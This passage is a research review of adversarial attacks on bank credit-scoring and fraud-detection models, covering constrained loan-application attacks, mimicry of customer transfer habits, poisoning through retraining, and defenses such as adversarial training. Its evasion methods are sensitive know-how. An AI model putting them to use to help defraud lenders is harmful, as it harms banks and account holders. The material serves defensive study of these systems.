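In other ways, the image experiments give the attacker too much freedom. Carlini and Wagner's attacker could change any pixel, while a borrower or card thief controls only some of the model's inputs and may never find a combination that fools both the model and the detector. A detector is therefore harder to evade if it depends on values that the attacker can't set.

Fraudsters also get less feedback, since they can't tell whether the model or the detector caused a refusal. They could get around this by building a surrogate model, but they would need suitable data. Carlini and Wagner's attacker had half of a public data set, while a lender's files are confidential. Secrecy is weaker protection against insiders, such as the loan officers at the European bank.

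Crafted applications don't have to look natural to a human eye, so attackers escape a constraint that helps image detectors. The density detector and the randomized classifier were among the most successful in 2017 because evading them required changes that were almost visible on images of digits. Doubling a stated income leaves no visible trace on an application, so catching it depends on whether the new figure is plausible and whether anyone verifies it. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a small change to a table of data can break a rule and still be hard for an analyst to notice. A lender therefore can't judge a detector by how much it forces attackers to change the input, as image researchers do. The lender should instead consider how much money or effort the change takes and which outside records would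 contradict it.

There is still little direct evidence from finance. *Foe for Fraud* (2025), a study of attacks on card fraud models, says it is unclear how far established attack methods apply to financial decisions based on tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues found only one defense designed for tabular data, and few tests of attacks against any defense. The defense they found adds relationships between fields that genuine records satisfy and crafted records are likely to break, unless the attacker accounts for them.

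Outside records are still a stronger check, which doesn't contradict Tramèr's result. A lender with a payroll record can detect a false income, but it can also put the payroll figure into the model and decide correctly without a detector.

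## Crafted loan applications that pass validity checks

A credit model should only receive records that obey the lender's rules, whereas the attackers in the image experiments could change any pixel. *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tested how much such rules protect an overdraft approval system at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. Attacks designed without the rules produced no usable records, while an attack that took them into account succeeded from about one in twelve starting points.

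### The overdraft experiment

When a payment exceeds a customer's account balance, the bank's system either approves the overdraft or recommends that an employee reject it. Employees review the recommended rejections and can overrule them, but approvals go through automatically, so no employee reviews a crafted request that the system wrongly approves.

The model is a random forest of 500 trees that uses 46 features. The bank trained it on 275,000 past requests, and it correctly classified about 80% of another 125,000. Ghamizi and colleagues assumed that an attacker could change 16 of the features but not the other 30, which the bank controls or calculates from the customer's history. The researchers had to keep the real features secret, so outsiders can't judge whether a customer could change all 16.

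A valid request also had to satisfy rules about its contents. For example, the payment must exceed the account balance, and a debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income. The table shows how often each attack fooled the model, and how often it did so with a valid record.

| Attack | Fooled the model | Fooled it with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping the tests in each tree | 74.9% | 0% |
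| First image attack, on a surrogate model | 17.3% | 0% |
| Second image attack, on a surrogate model | 80.0% | 0% |
| Flipping tests, adjusted for the rules | 25.9% | 0% |
| Search guided only by the rules | 57.2% | 0% |
| CoEvA2 | 27.1% | 17.2% |

The first three attacks started from test requests the model had classified correctly, and the others started from 4,000 requests it had correctly rejected.

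CoEvA2, the researchers' own attack, makes many altered versions of a rejected request, keeps the better ones and combines them. It searches for versions that change the decision, obey the rules, stay close to the original request and make the amount requested as large as possible. It uses the model's estimated probabilities but requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings. Only half of its valid successes involved an overdraft of more than 1,000 currency units, the minimum the researchers set for a relevant attack. Counting only those, it succeeded from 8.45% of the starting points.

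Without the aim of staying close to the original request, CoEvA2 produced no valid records, probably because the original satisfies all the rules and most distant records break at least one. Ghamizi and colleagues also report more than 13,000 valid crafted requests. That is about 39 for each successful starting point, nearly all of the 40 records each search kept at the end, so many of them may be near-copies.

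The attack needed much more access than a customer has. Each search ran for 10,000 rounds, and the 4,000 searches took about 24 days on the bank's server. An outsider would have to search on a surrogate model and hope that the results carried over to the real one. Successful requests tended to be for the largest overdraft the system allows. A lower limit on automatic approvals would send these requests to an employee, though an attacker who knew the limit could ask for slightly less.

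### Retraining the overdraft model

Ghamizi and colleagues proposed adversarial training as a remedy. They added 4,000 successful crafted requests to the training data, labeled for rejection, and retrained the model. They then ran CoEvA2 from 4,000 new starting points, and it found no valid crafted request.

The 4,000 failed attempts are strong evidence that this particular attack rarely works on the retrained model. If its true success rate were even 0.1%, that many failures in a row would happen only about 2% of the time. But the researchers used the same search with similar settings, and an attacker might try a different one. They also don't report how many honest requests the retrained model wrongly rejects.

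They suggest running both models side by side. If the old model approves a request and the retrained one rejects it, the request is likely to be crafted. The usefulness of this check depends on how often the two models disagree about honest customers. The bank handled about 13,300 requests a month. If the models disagreed in this way on 2% of them, employees would have about 270 extra cases to review each month, perhaps none of them crafted.

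### Checking the arithmetic of a loan

Suppose an applicant wants to borrow 10,000 euros for 36 months at 1% interest a month. The monthly installment $A$ depends on the amount $P$, the monthly rate $r$ and the number of months $n$:

$$A = \frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 0.01}{1-1.01^{-36}} = 332.14$$

If the record gives an installment of 290 euros, the check rejects it, because no loan on those terms has that installment.

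An attack designed for images often produces an invalid loan application because it changes each field as it would a pixel, independently and by any amount. If a smaller installment improves the score, the attack lowers the installment, which may then no longer match the amount, rate and term. It might also set the term to 36.4 months, which the lender doesn't offer.

A constrained attack changes related fields together so that the altered record still passes the validity check. For example, it can pair an installment of 290 euros with a 36-month loan of about 8,731 euros, or it can keep the original 10,000 euros and spread it over 60 months, which lowers the installment to 222.44 euros.

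An applicant could make either of these changes honestly. Someone who asks for a smaller loan may really want one, and may be more likely to repay it. The experiments treat a bad loan as bad even after the attack changes it, so some of the attacks counted as successful may be requests that a lender would be right to approve.

To build rules into a search, researchers convert each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it and grows as the record moves further from obeying it. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, give an example based on loans from LendingClub, the website whose borrowers' rounded incomes Eid and colleagues studied. The term $t$ must be 36 or 60 months, and the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts:

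$$\text{penalty} = \min\left(|t-36|,\ |t-60|\right) + \max\left(0,\ \text{open} - \text{total}\right)$$

A record with a 41-month term and 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 7, with 5 from the term and 2 from the accounts. The attack searches for changes that reduce the penalty to zero and change the model's decision. For exact equations, such as the installment formula, it can recalculate the dependent field after every step.

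A lender would normally calculate the installment itself from the applicant's form, so a dishonest applicant's record would pass this check without any effort. The rules stop attacks that edit the model's inputs directly, which an applicant does not do. The zeros in the overdraft table therefore show that the standard attacks were unrealistic, not that the bank was safe from its customers. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, 2023) addresses a similar problem in card fraud. Attackers can change raw features that feed into aggregated ones, so anyone who trains a model on crafted payments has to update the aggregated features to match each change in the raw ones.

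Rule checks are more useful against someone who can write to the lender's systems, such as an insider or a business partner that sends complete records. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, describes a system that quarantines any record that breaks a rule and returns an ordinary rejection, which hides the reason from the attacker. A lender could also log the broken rules, since an unusual number from one source may be a sign of probing.

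### The LendingClub experiments

The LendingClub data cover about 1.2 million loans, of which about 20% were written off and the rest fully repaid. LendingClub had approved all of them. The researchers use "rejected" to mean the written-off loans, which a good model should refuse.

The attacks start only from these bad loans, so the "Clean" column in the published results is the share of bad loans the model catches when nobody attacks it, not its overall accuracy. "Robust accuracy" is the share it still catches under attack. If an altered record breaks a rule, the attack counts as a failure.

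The table below shows both measures for five types of neural network designed for tabular data. The figures for the attack that ignores the rules come from *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which compares more than 200 models.

| Network | Bad loans caught, no attack | Attack ignores the rules | Attack obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
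| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% |

Four of the five networks caught almost no bad loans once the attack produced applications that passed the validity checks. A lender that tested its model only with the first attack would have missed this and concluded that all five were perfectly safe. Performance on ordinary loans did not predict the weakness either, because STG caught slightly fewer bad loans than the other networks when nobody attacked it but far more under attack.

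The rule-abiding attack first uses a fast method that follows the slope of the model's score, then a slower search similar to CoEvA2 on the remaining loans. When the fast method recalculated dependent fields at every step, TabNet caught 6.3% of the bad loans, compared with 30.4% without the recalculation.

These attacks could change an application substantially. The limit was a total distance of 0.5. If each field runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one field by half its range, or four fields by a quarter each. For incomes between 0 and 200,000 euros, half the range is 100,000 euros, a misstatement that a single payslip would expose. Even at a distance of 0.25, RLN caught no bad loans and TabNet caught 0.7%, while VIME caught 17.0% and TabTransformer 23.8%.

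Tree ensembles were vulnerable too. A random forest caught 64.3% of bad loans without an attack and 22.3% when the search targeted it directly. XGBoost fell from 68.3% to 9.1%. Records crafted on surrogate neural networks worked about as well as the direct attack against XGBoost, which caught 9.4%, and better than the direct attack against the random forest, which caught 5.3%. These last two figures are for the most successful of five surrogates, and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one that was.

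The 2023 version also sorts attackers into ten scenarios by their access to the model, its training data and the rules. In one of the weakest, the attacker has only similar data, such as a public set of loans from another bank. The 2023 LendingClub figures come from an earlier form of the attack and differ somewhat from the later ones. For example, TabTransformer still caught 13.5% of bad loans in the 2023 version, compared with 7.9% in the later one.

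A longer list of rules can slow an attack without stopping it. Simonetto and colleagues also tested the networks on computer traffic, where valid records had to obey 360 rules, compared with ten for the loans. RLN still caught 94% of malicious connections under the standard search, but none when the search ran ten times as long. TabTransformer and STG still caught about 95% under the longer search, so the protection depended on the model as well as the rules.

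### Adversarial training and the cost to good borrowers

Adversarial training greatly improved the robust accuracy of some LendingClub models. But robust accuracy covers only bad loans, so a model can improve its score by refusing more people. The last column of the next table shows the share of good borrowers that each model would refuse, calculated from the precision and recall published in *Tabular Bench* and the fact that about 20% of the loans went bad. Some versions of the models also trained on artificial loan records generated by a separate program.

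| Model and training | Bad loans caught, no attack | Bad loans caught under attack | Good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN, standard | 68.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| RLN, adversarial | 69.5% | 63.0% | 39% |
| TabTransformer, standard | 69.5% | 7.9% | 38% |
| TabTransformer, adversarial | 73.9% | 70.3% | 45% |
| VIME, adversarial | 65.5% | 10.4% | 35% |
| VIME, adversarial with artificial loans | 67.8% | 66.1% | 39% |
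| STG, adversarial with artificial loans | 82.0% | 81.2% | 58% |
| TabNet, adversarial with artificial loans | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The TabNet model in the last row has perfect robust accuracy because it rejects every application. The STG model has the next-best score, but it would reject well over half of the good borrowers. RLN's result is much better. Adversarial training raised the share of bad loans it caught under attack from zero to 63%, and the share of good borrowers it rejected rose by only about 2 percentage points.

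Adversarial training can also make a model approve too many bad loans. Without artificial loans, it produced a TabNet model that approved every application and an STG model that caught only 15.6% of bad loans even when it wasn't under attack.

Simonetto and colleagues report that, across the LendingClub models, the correlation between ordinary performance (again, the share of bad loans caught) and robust performance rose from 0.15 with standard training to 0.76 with adversarial training. Part of the correlation may therefore come from models that refuse nearly everyone, and so score high on both measures, or refuse nearly no one, and so score low on both.

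Every model in the table refused more than a third of good borrowers, so a lender wouldn't use any of them without changes. A lender could move the cut-off to refuse fewer people, but the published results don't show how many crafted applications would then pass.

The crafted records used for the basic adversarial training did not have to pass the validity checks. According to the 2023 version, such records are sufficient and take much less computation to produce. They were sufficient for RLN and TabTransformer, but VIME still caught only 10.4% of bad loans under attack.

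### Records that obey the rules but look unusual

A loan application can pass every validity check and still be implausible. No rule forbids a part-time shop assistant from reporting an income of 180,000 euros, although very few real applicants would report that combination. Statistical checks are meant to detect such combinations, and researchers have begun to measure whether attacks avoid producing them.

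He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, compared five attacks on four types of model, using 11 data sets. As well as counting successes, they measured how far each attack moved a record, how many fields it changed, whether it changed fields that normally vary little, and how often the result was an outlier. For outliers they used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how fields vary together:

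$$MD(x^{adv}, x) = \sqrt{(x^{adv}-x)\,V^{-1}\,(x^{adv}-x)^{T}}$$

Here $V$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each field varies and how much it varies together with each other field. A record is an outlier if its distance exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of fields.

Suppose a lender looks at income and monthly spending, which have a correlation of 0.9, and measures each customer's Mahalanobis distance from the average customer. Someone who is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.05, while someone with the same income but average spending has a distance of 4.59. If the lender sets the threshold at 2.45, which 5% of normal records would exceed, only the second customer is an outlier. An applicant who inflates their income may therefore avoid being flagged by also raising their stated spending.

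He and colleagues describe the measure as a distance from the original data set, but their formula compares the altered record with the original record. A lender can't calculate that distance because it never sees the truthful application. It would have to measure the distance from its typical customers instead, as in the example.

The threshold also rises with the number of fields. One of the data sets has 105 columns after the researchers convert its categories into numbers, which makes the 5% threshold about 11.4. If the columns were unrelated, an attacker could change one by 11 standard deviations without the record counting as an outlier. A check on a small group of closely related fields is therefore likely to catch more than a single distance over the whole application.

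Success rates depended heavily on the data. On electricity market records, all five attacks had very high success rates. On census and criminal justice records, the three attacks that limit the change to any single field succeeded more often than the two designed to keep the total change small. Larger changes were generally needed to cause mistakes in the two models based on transformers, a type of neural network also used for text.

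These rates are only a rough guide to lending. None of the 11 data sets concerns loans, the attacker knew everything about the model, and any wrong answer counted as a success. With a loan model, success would include getting a creditworthy applicant refused, which no applicant would want.

Attackers can also design their method to produce plausible records. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a short code and rebuilds the record from it. The attack changes the code instead of the individual fields. The network has learned how fields vary together in normal records, so a rebuilt record with a higher income will tend to have higher spending too. Across six data sets, this produced far fewer outliers than attacks that alter the fields directly.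 The researchers also count how many attacks both fool the model and avoid being outliers. For a lender that uses an anomaly detector, this is a better measure than the success rate alone.

Such an attack undermines a detector that relies on the same statistical patterns, much as outlier detectors missed small changes to the inputs of tree ensembles. But the attack has weaknesses. A rebuilt record is only approximately right, so its installment may not match its loan amount to the cent, and an exact rule check could catch the mismatch. Rebuilding may also change fields that an applicant can't control, such as the credit bureau's record of past debts.

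### Choosing checks that cost money to pass

Most of these experiments measure an attack by how far it moves a record. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that a defender should instead consider what the changes cost the attacker and what the attacker gains. If changing field $i$ costs $c_i$ and a successful application is worth $G$, the attack pays only when

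$$\sum_i c_i(x_i, x_i^{adv}) < G.$$

Suppose a dishonest applicant would gain 3,000 euros from a loan, and the cheapest set of changes that fools the model costs 400 euros. The attack is profitable. If a new check raises the minimum cost to 3,500 euros, the attack loses money, even though the model itself is as easy to fool as before.

Checks that look equally strict can also differ in how much they cost to pass with a false application. The installment rule is exact, but satisfying it costs nothing. Requesting a year of deposit records directly from the applicant's bank is a much looser check, since real incomes vary from month to month, but faking the deposits requires moving real money through an account. An applicant who wants to be added to a stranger's credit card account has to pay for the place.

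A lender's protection depends on the cheapest way to pass its checks. If the lender makes it expensive to fake an income but accepts whatever debts the applicant states, the attacker can leave out a debt, as loan officers at the European bank may have done. Costs are also hard to estimate, and a group can share them. Forged payroll records that cost 2,000 euros are expensive for one application, but if a group uses them for 20, they add only 100 euros to each.

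Simonetto and colleagues tested a search method from this line of research on LendingClub data, limiting it by distance rather than money. The five networks still caught 39% to 61% of bad loans under this attack. It was much weaker than the researchers' own attack on four of the networks and slightly stronger on STG.

### Showing a reviewer what to verify

Another approach is to help employees decide what to check. *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense* (Renard, Laugel and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing a human expert the fields critical to the model's decision on a particular application. The expert can then verify those fields before the lender pays out.

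Suppose a model approves an applicant who states an income of 46,000 euros and savings of 20,000 euros. The lender's software tries other values and finds that the model would refuse the application if the income were 44,500 euros, but would still approve it if the applicant had no savings. The employee reviewing the application should ask for a payslip and needn't spend time checking the savings account.

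Software can search an approved application for a decisive field, one that would turn the approval into a rejection if it alone were changed. This field can vary from one applicant to the next, so the search differs from listing the fields that attacks on a model change most often. The lender doesn't need to know what the truthful application would have looked like. But the search can't distinguish a lie from the truth on its own, since every honest applicant near the cut-off also has a decisive field. An applicant who exaggerates several fields may have no single decisive field, because the model would still approve the application if any one of them were corrected. The software would then have to test combinations of fields.

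The lender would also have to apply the method to approvals. At BGL BNP Paribas, employees looked only at requests that the model had marked for rejection, so they would not have seen successful crafted requests. Reviewing every approval would remove much of the benefit of automation, but a lender could limit the review to large loans whose decisive fields nobody has verified.

### The EU AI Act

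The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires them to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from this category. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this requirement, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

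## Bank and card fraud systems against fraudsters who adapt

A thief who takes over a bank account or uses a stolen card can choose the amount and time of a payment but can't directly set the aggregated features that many fraud models compute from the customer's history. The thief can still imitate that history if they can see it, change it gradually with payments that the bank accepts, or learn by trial and error which payments pass. Researchers have tested all three approaches, often by adding invented fraud to real payment records.

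### How BankSealer profiles each customer

BankSealer ranks a bank's transfers by risk so that analysts can investigate the riskiest ones. It is an anomaly detector that keeps a separate record of each customer's normal behavior. Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano developed it with data from a large Italian bank and later tested how well it resists evasion. *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) explains how BankSealer works.

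BankSealer sorts a customer's past transfers into ranges by amount and time of day. It also counts how often the customer has paid each recipient and used each internet address. The score of a new transfer $t$ is

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{1}{f(t_i)},$$

where $f(t_i)$ is the number of past transfers with the same value of feature $i$, divided by the number with the customer's most common value. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1.

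Suppose a customer has made 40 transfers. Thirty were below 100 euros, 8 were between 100 and 500 euros, and 2 were larger. By time of day, 24 were in the afternoon, 12 in the morning and 4 in the evening. If only amount and time count, with equal weights and natural logarithms, an afternoon transfer of 90 euros scores 0, a morning transfer of 300 euros scores about 1.0, and an evening transfer of 2,000 euros scores about 2.2. BankSealer then multiplies the score by the amount, which moves the largest transfer much further up the list.

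In a separate check, BankSealer adds up each customer's transfers over time and raises the risk score when the total amount or the number of transfers exceeds the customer's average by more than one standard deviation. This helps catch a series of payments that look harmless individually. For customers with little history, BankSealer also uses the profiles of similar customers.

The bank knew of no fraud in its data, so its experts helped the researchers simulate some. The researchers added enough fraud to make up 1% of transfers, then counted how much appeared in the top 1% of the ranking. When malware redirected a customer's own transfer to a different domestic account, BankSealer caught 45% of cases among customers with enough history, compared with 18% for a version with one profile for the whole bank. When the money went abroad, the rates were 81% and 77%. Individual profiles therefore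 helped most when the fraud looked ordinary for the bank's customers as a whole.

### Imitating a customer's habits

Carminati and colleagues then tested BankSealer against mimicry. Their attacker knew the algorithm, had malware on the customer's computer, and had watched the account long enough to estimate the profile. The attacker could choose only the amount and time of each transfer, because the money had to go to an accomplice's account. The attacker tried to steal as much as possible while keeping each transfer's estimated risk in the lower half of the ranking and the totals below the alarm thresholds.

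The table shows how many crafted transfers the analysts would find, depending on how far down the ranking they read. The attacker submitted about 100 transfers.

| Part of the ranking that analysts read | Customers with enough history | All customers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 19% | 5% |
| Top 5% | 100% | 30% |
| Top 11% | 100% | 100% |

The bank's analysts could check about 1% to 5% of transfers. If they checked 5%, they would have found every crafted transfer from customers with enough history, but only about one in 20 of the transfers they checked would have been crafted. When customers with little history were included, the analysts would have missed most of the attack, because BankSealer can't reliably model those customers' normal behavior.

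The attacker aimed for the lower half of the ranking, but all the transfers from well-documented customers landed in the top 5%, so the attacker's risk estimates must have been far too low. This may be partly because paying someone for the first time raises the score, and the attacker couldn't disguise the recipient. The check on totals over time did worst, because the attacker had designed the transfers to stay below its thresholds.

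The paper also reports much higher detection rates, up to 88%, for an attacker who submitted about 10,000 transfers. But by the published rates, crafted transfers made up about a quarter of that test set, and analysts would have had to read an equal number of transfers to reach those detection rates. If they had read only the top 1%, they would have found 3% to 4% of the crafted transfers.

In 2018, Carminati and colleagues knew of no malware that could carry out such an attack. They expected criminals to develop it if enough banks adopted systems like BankSealer to make the investment worthwhile.

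### Testing transfers on a surrogate model

An attacker who doesn't know the bank's algorithm can build a surrogate model and try out transfers on it. Carminati, Santini and colleagues studied this approach in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. They added simulated fraud to two sets of real transfers from an Italian banking group.

Attacks designed for images don't work directly on such systems because they may choose values for the aggregated features that no series of real transfers could produce. For example, an image attack might find that a payment would pass if the customer had made one transfer today and the day's total were zero. The researchers' attacker therefore starts with a possible transfer, computes the aggregated features it would produce, and keeps it only if the surrogate accepts the result.

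An attacker needs the victim's past transfers to compute those features, and the researchers assumed that the attacker had seen one month of them. Among customers who made more than five transfers a month, that was 18 transfers on average, with a median of 11. Even their "black-box" attacker had this history and a set of similar transfers, which is much more than someone with a stolen card number would normally have.

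The attack evaded detection 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector. Knowing more about the detector helped the attacker little unless the attacker knew everything. A bank may therefore gain less protection from keeping its algorithm secret than from preventing criminals from seeing its customers' histories.

### When accepted fraud becomes training data

Both of these attacks targeted detectors that did not change. Lunghi and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that most attacks had been developed against such static systems, although payment companies work with a continuous stream of new data. Companies retrain their models on this stream to keep up with customers' changing habits. If they label every payment that raised no alarm as legitimate, the model learns from undetected fraud to treat fraud as normal, an effect researchers call poisoning.

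Fraud that a bank accepts can affect later decisions in two ways. It enters the training data mislabelled as legitimate, which may move the model's decision boundary. It also becomes part of the victim's history, which changes the aggregated features even if the model stays the same. Suppose a customer has made ten transfers in the past month, averaging 200 euros. A fraudulent transfer of 350 euros is 150 euros above that average. If the bank accepts two such transfers, the average rises to 225 euros, and a transfer of 375 euros is then also 150 euros above average. If the fraudster uses the same recipient again, that recipient is no longer new either.

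Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested poisoning on six detectors trained on about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank, with simulated fraud added. The detectors caught 90% to 94% of ordinary simulated fraud but also flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate transfers, which would already be a lot for a bank whose analysts can check at most 5% of transfers.

In each simulation, an attacker stole from 30 customers over two months while the bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks. The attacker could see the victims' transfers and had a surrogate model trained on older data from the same bank. After each success, they tried to steal more. If the detector flagged a transfer, the bank froze the account and the attacker lost access to that victim.

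Attackers without full knowledge of the detector stole between about 42,000 and 388,000 euros on average, depending on the detector and on how quickly they raised the amounts. The detectors eventually protected 53% to 91% of the victims, but often only after the attacker had taken some money. An attacker with full knowledge stole up to 1.03 million euros and was never caught, because the test let it check every transfer on an exact copy of the detector and send only those that passed.

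These results depend heavily on the assumption that nobody complains. The most damaging attack on a support vector machine by an attacker with no knowledge of the detector cost each victim an average of about 11,700 euros. Real customers would probably notice long before two months had passed, and a bank that acted on their complaints could correct the labels before retraining.

It is also unclear how much of the theft was due to retraining. The published results don't include a detector that the bank never retrained, and the attackers would have tried to steal more each week in any case. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference overall. When the attacker lacked full knowledge, crafted transfers made up fewer than one in 4,000 transactions. So few wrong labels may have changed the model only slightly, in which case the changes to each victim's history could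 have mattered more.

### Training on invented fraud

Paladini and colleagues propose a defense that exposes the model to crafted transfers before a criminal submits any. Whenever the bank retrains its model, it does the following:

1. It picks some recent legitimate transfers at random.
2. It keeps the amount and time of each one but replaces the recipient and the details of the internet connection.
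3. It recomputes the aggregated features and scores the altered transfers with the current model.
4. It labels those that pass as fraud, adds them to the training data in place of the originals, and trains the model again.

The altered transfers resemble mimicry because the amounts and times are normal for the customer, while the recipient and connection are not. The bank needs an initial set of clean past transfers and a general idea of how attackers behave, but it doesn't need to know a particular attacker's plan.

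The table shows the average amounts, in euros, stolen from the 30 victims when the bank retrained every two weeks. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine are simpler models that add up weighted features.

| Detector | No defense, attacker knows nothing about it | Defense, attacker knows nothing about it | Defense, attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 187,000 | 1,300 | 102,000 |
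| Random forest | 55,000 | 3,800 | 89,000 |
| Support vector machine | 291,000 | 25,000 | 247,000 |
| Logistic regression | 256,000 | 63,000 | 295,000 |
| Neural network | 267,000 | 114,000 | 326,000 |
| Random forest with an autoencoder | 53,000 | 49,000 | 207,000 |

XGBoost and the random forest, both tree ensembles, did best. With the defense, they stopped nearly all theft by an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. On average, the defense barely improved the combined model with an autoencoder. In one test of that model, the attacker stole 32% more with the defense than without it, though the paper's introduction lists this figure as a reduction.

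The defense reduced losses to an attacker who knew everything by 18% to 84%, depending on the detector and the attacker's strategy. The attacker still found transfers that passed, but fewer. This attacker tested transfers on the defended model but generated them the same way as before. Paladini and colleagues leave attacks designed to defeat the defense for future work, so the last column is not yet a worst case by the rules for fair tests developed for image detectors.

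The defense works mainly by stopping the first theft from each customer. Attackers who succeeded at the first theft could often keep increasing the amounts, sometimes faster than without the defense. The researchers suggest this is because their invented fraud doesn't represent the later stages of an attack well.

False positives rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. XGBoost wrongly flagged 5.0% of legitimate transfers before the change, so an increase in that range would raise its rate to between 5.7% and 9.2%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends partly on how many fraudsters adapt, because the bank would wrongly flag more transfers every day but benefit only when someone attacks in this way.

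Paladini and colleagues also tried using two anomaly detectors to remove poisoned records from the training data. Neither helped consistently, because the crafted transfers resembled the victims' own and so weren't outliers. With the detectors, the change in the amount stolen by an attacker who knew nothing about the system ranged from a 19% decrease to a 46% increase. The researchers attribute such swings mostly to the random choice of victims. Given that variation, the 6% average improvement for the combined model could easily be chance, but the 99% improvement for XGBoost could not.

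### Learning from approvals and refusals

The attackers in the Milan experiments could all see their victims' past transfers, which a fraudster with a stolen card usually can't. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that most card fraudsters seem to ignore the cardholder's earlier behavior when they first use a stolen card. It therefore studies an attacker who has no data on past payments and learns only from whether each new payment is accepted.

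Their attacker uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Here, an action is a choice of values for a payment, and an accepted payment earns the reward. The attacker knows in general terms how the company builds its features but doesn't have the model or any training data. Every test is also a real attempt at fraud, so the program has to balance trying new values against repeating ones that have worked.

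The defender used either a random forest or a neural network, and also rejected any value among the most extreme 10% in the training data to stop the attacker from succeeding with absurd values.

Lunghi and colleagues used simulated card payments and varied which aggregated features the attacker could control. The table shows the share of crafted payments that passed, averaged over the first 300 and the first 4,000 attempts.

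| Histories outside the attacker's control | Forest, 300 | Forest, 4,000 | Network, 300 | Network, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 75% | 72% | 89% |
| Merchant's | 12% | 53% | 64% | 91% |
| Customer's | 32% | 74% | 79% | 92% |
| Customer's and merchant's | 24% | 28% | 80% | 97% |

The last row shows the most realistic case for a card thief, who can choose an amount but can't set either history. In that case, 28% of the payments got past the random forest and 97% got past the neural network.

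The forest missed 18% of ordinary fraud in the simulated data and the network missed 19%, so the two models seemed almost equally good before the attack. The attacker did only about 10 percentage points better than ordinary fraudsters against the forest, but 78 points better against the network. A company that compared the models only on past fraud would have had little reason to prefer the forest.

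The averages also include the early attempts, when the program had learned little. We calculate from the published figures that about 98% of payments passed the network between attempts 1,001 and 4,000, compared with about 29% for the forest. The program learned almost nothing useful from attacking the forest, as a simpler attacker who picked values at random from a plausible range got 26% of payments past it.

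### How many cards the attacker needs

Lunghi and colleagues (2023) did not settle how many stolen cards would make a learning attacker a realistic threat, but the newer results allow a rough estimate. Suppose the company blocks a card whenever it declines a payment, and the attacker can keep using the others. Against the neural network, the attacker would lose about 60 cards in the first 300 attempts and about 120 in all 4,000. Against the forest, the attacker would lose about 2,900 cards in 4,000 attempts.

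The true numbers would be higher, since cardholders also report fraud after a payment goes through. But 60 cards is not many for an organized group, so the expense of stolen cards would not by itself protect a company that used the neural network.

The experiment was easier for the attacker than a real payment system in other ways. The defender did not retrain the model or look for patterns across payments. An attacker who finds a combination of values that works will tend to repeat it, and thousands of similar payments might attract attention, as card testing does. The attacker also got immediate and final answers, which a real fraudster can't count on. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge several of these differences and say that their attack is not an immediate threat to any real system.

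The defender's rule was too strict. A rule that rejects the most extreme 10% of amounts will turn away about a tenth of ordinary payments. If it applied to five unrelated values, it would turn away 41%, and no company could accept losing that many. The paper doesn't report how many legitimate payments the rule rejected. A more realistic rule would give the attacker a wider range of values to choose from.

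### When a customer's history protects the account

Aggregated features made the forest much harder to evade but didn't protect the neural network. The attacker succeeded against the network more often as the number of features it couldn't set increased. With fewer values to choose, the attacker's program may have found a good combination sooner. A well-chosen amount also seems to have outweighed a suspicious history in the network's scoring, although the experiment doesn't show why.

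Which history the model uses also matters. With 4,000 attempts against the forest, losing control of the customer's history barely changed the attacker's success rate, but losing control of the merchant's history cut it from 75% to 53%. Losing control of both had a far larger effect than losing either one. These differences may reflect the simulator's fraud patterns, so they don't show which history a real company should rely on.

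Another advantage of merchant histories is that malware on a customer's computer doesn't reveal them. Lunghi and colleagues point out that the earlier attacks on banking systems would have been harder if the detectors had used such features, because the attacker would also have needed to control the terminal.

The forest offered less protection on a widely used set of about 250,000 real card payments made by European cardholders in 2013. The data's owners had disguised the meaning of most features, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control. Even when the attacker controlled only a quarter of the features, 64% to 69% of crafted payments passed the forest over 4,000 attempts, and 96% passed the network. The forest missed only 9% of ordinary fraud in these data. The 28% from the simulated payments is therefore not a general estimate of how well forests resist this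 attack.

Results on artificial data with no connection to payments varied even more. With three quarters of the features out of the attacker's reach, between 1% and 7% of crafted inputs passed the forest on the two easier problems, and about 61% did on the hardest. On that hardest problem, the neural network caught 83% of ordinary positive cases, compared with the forest's 74%, but it let through about 87% of the crafted ones.

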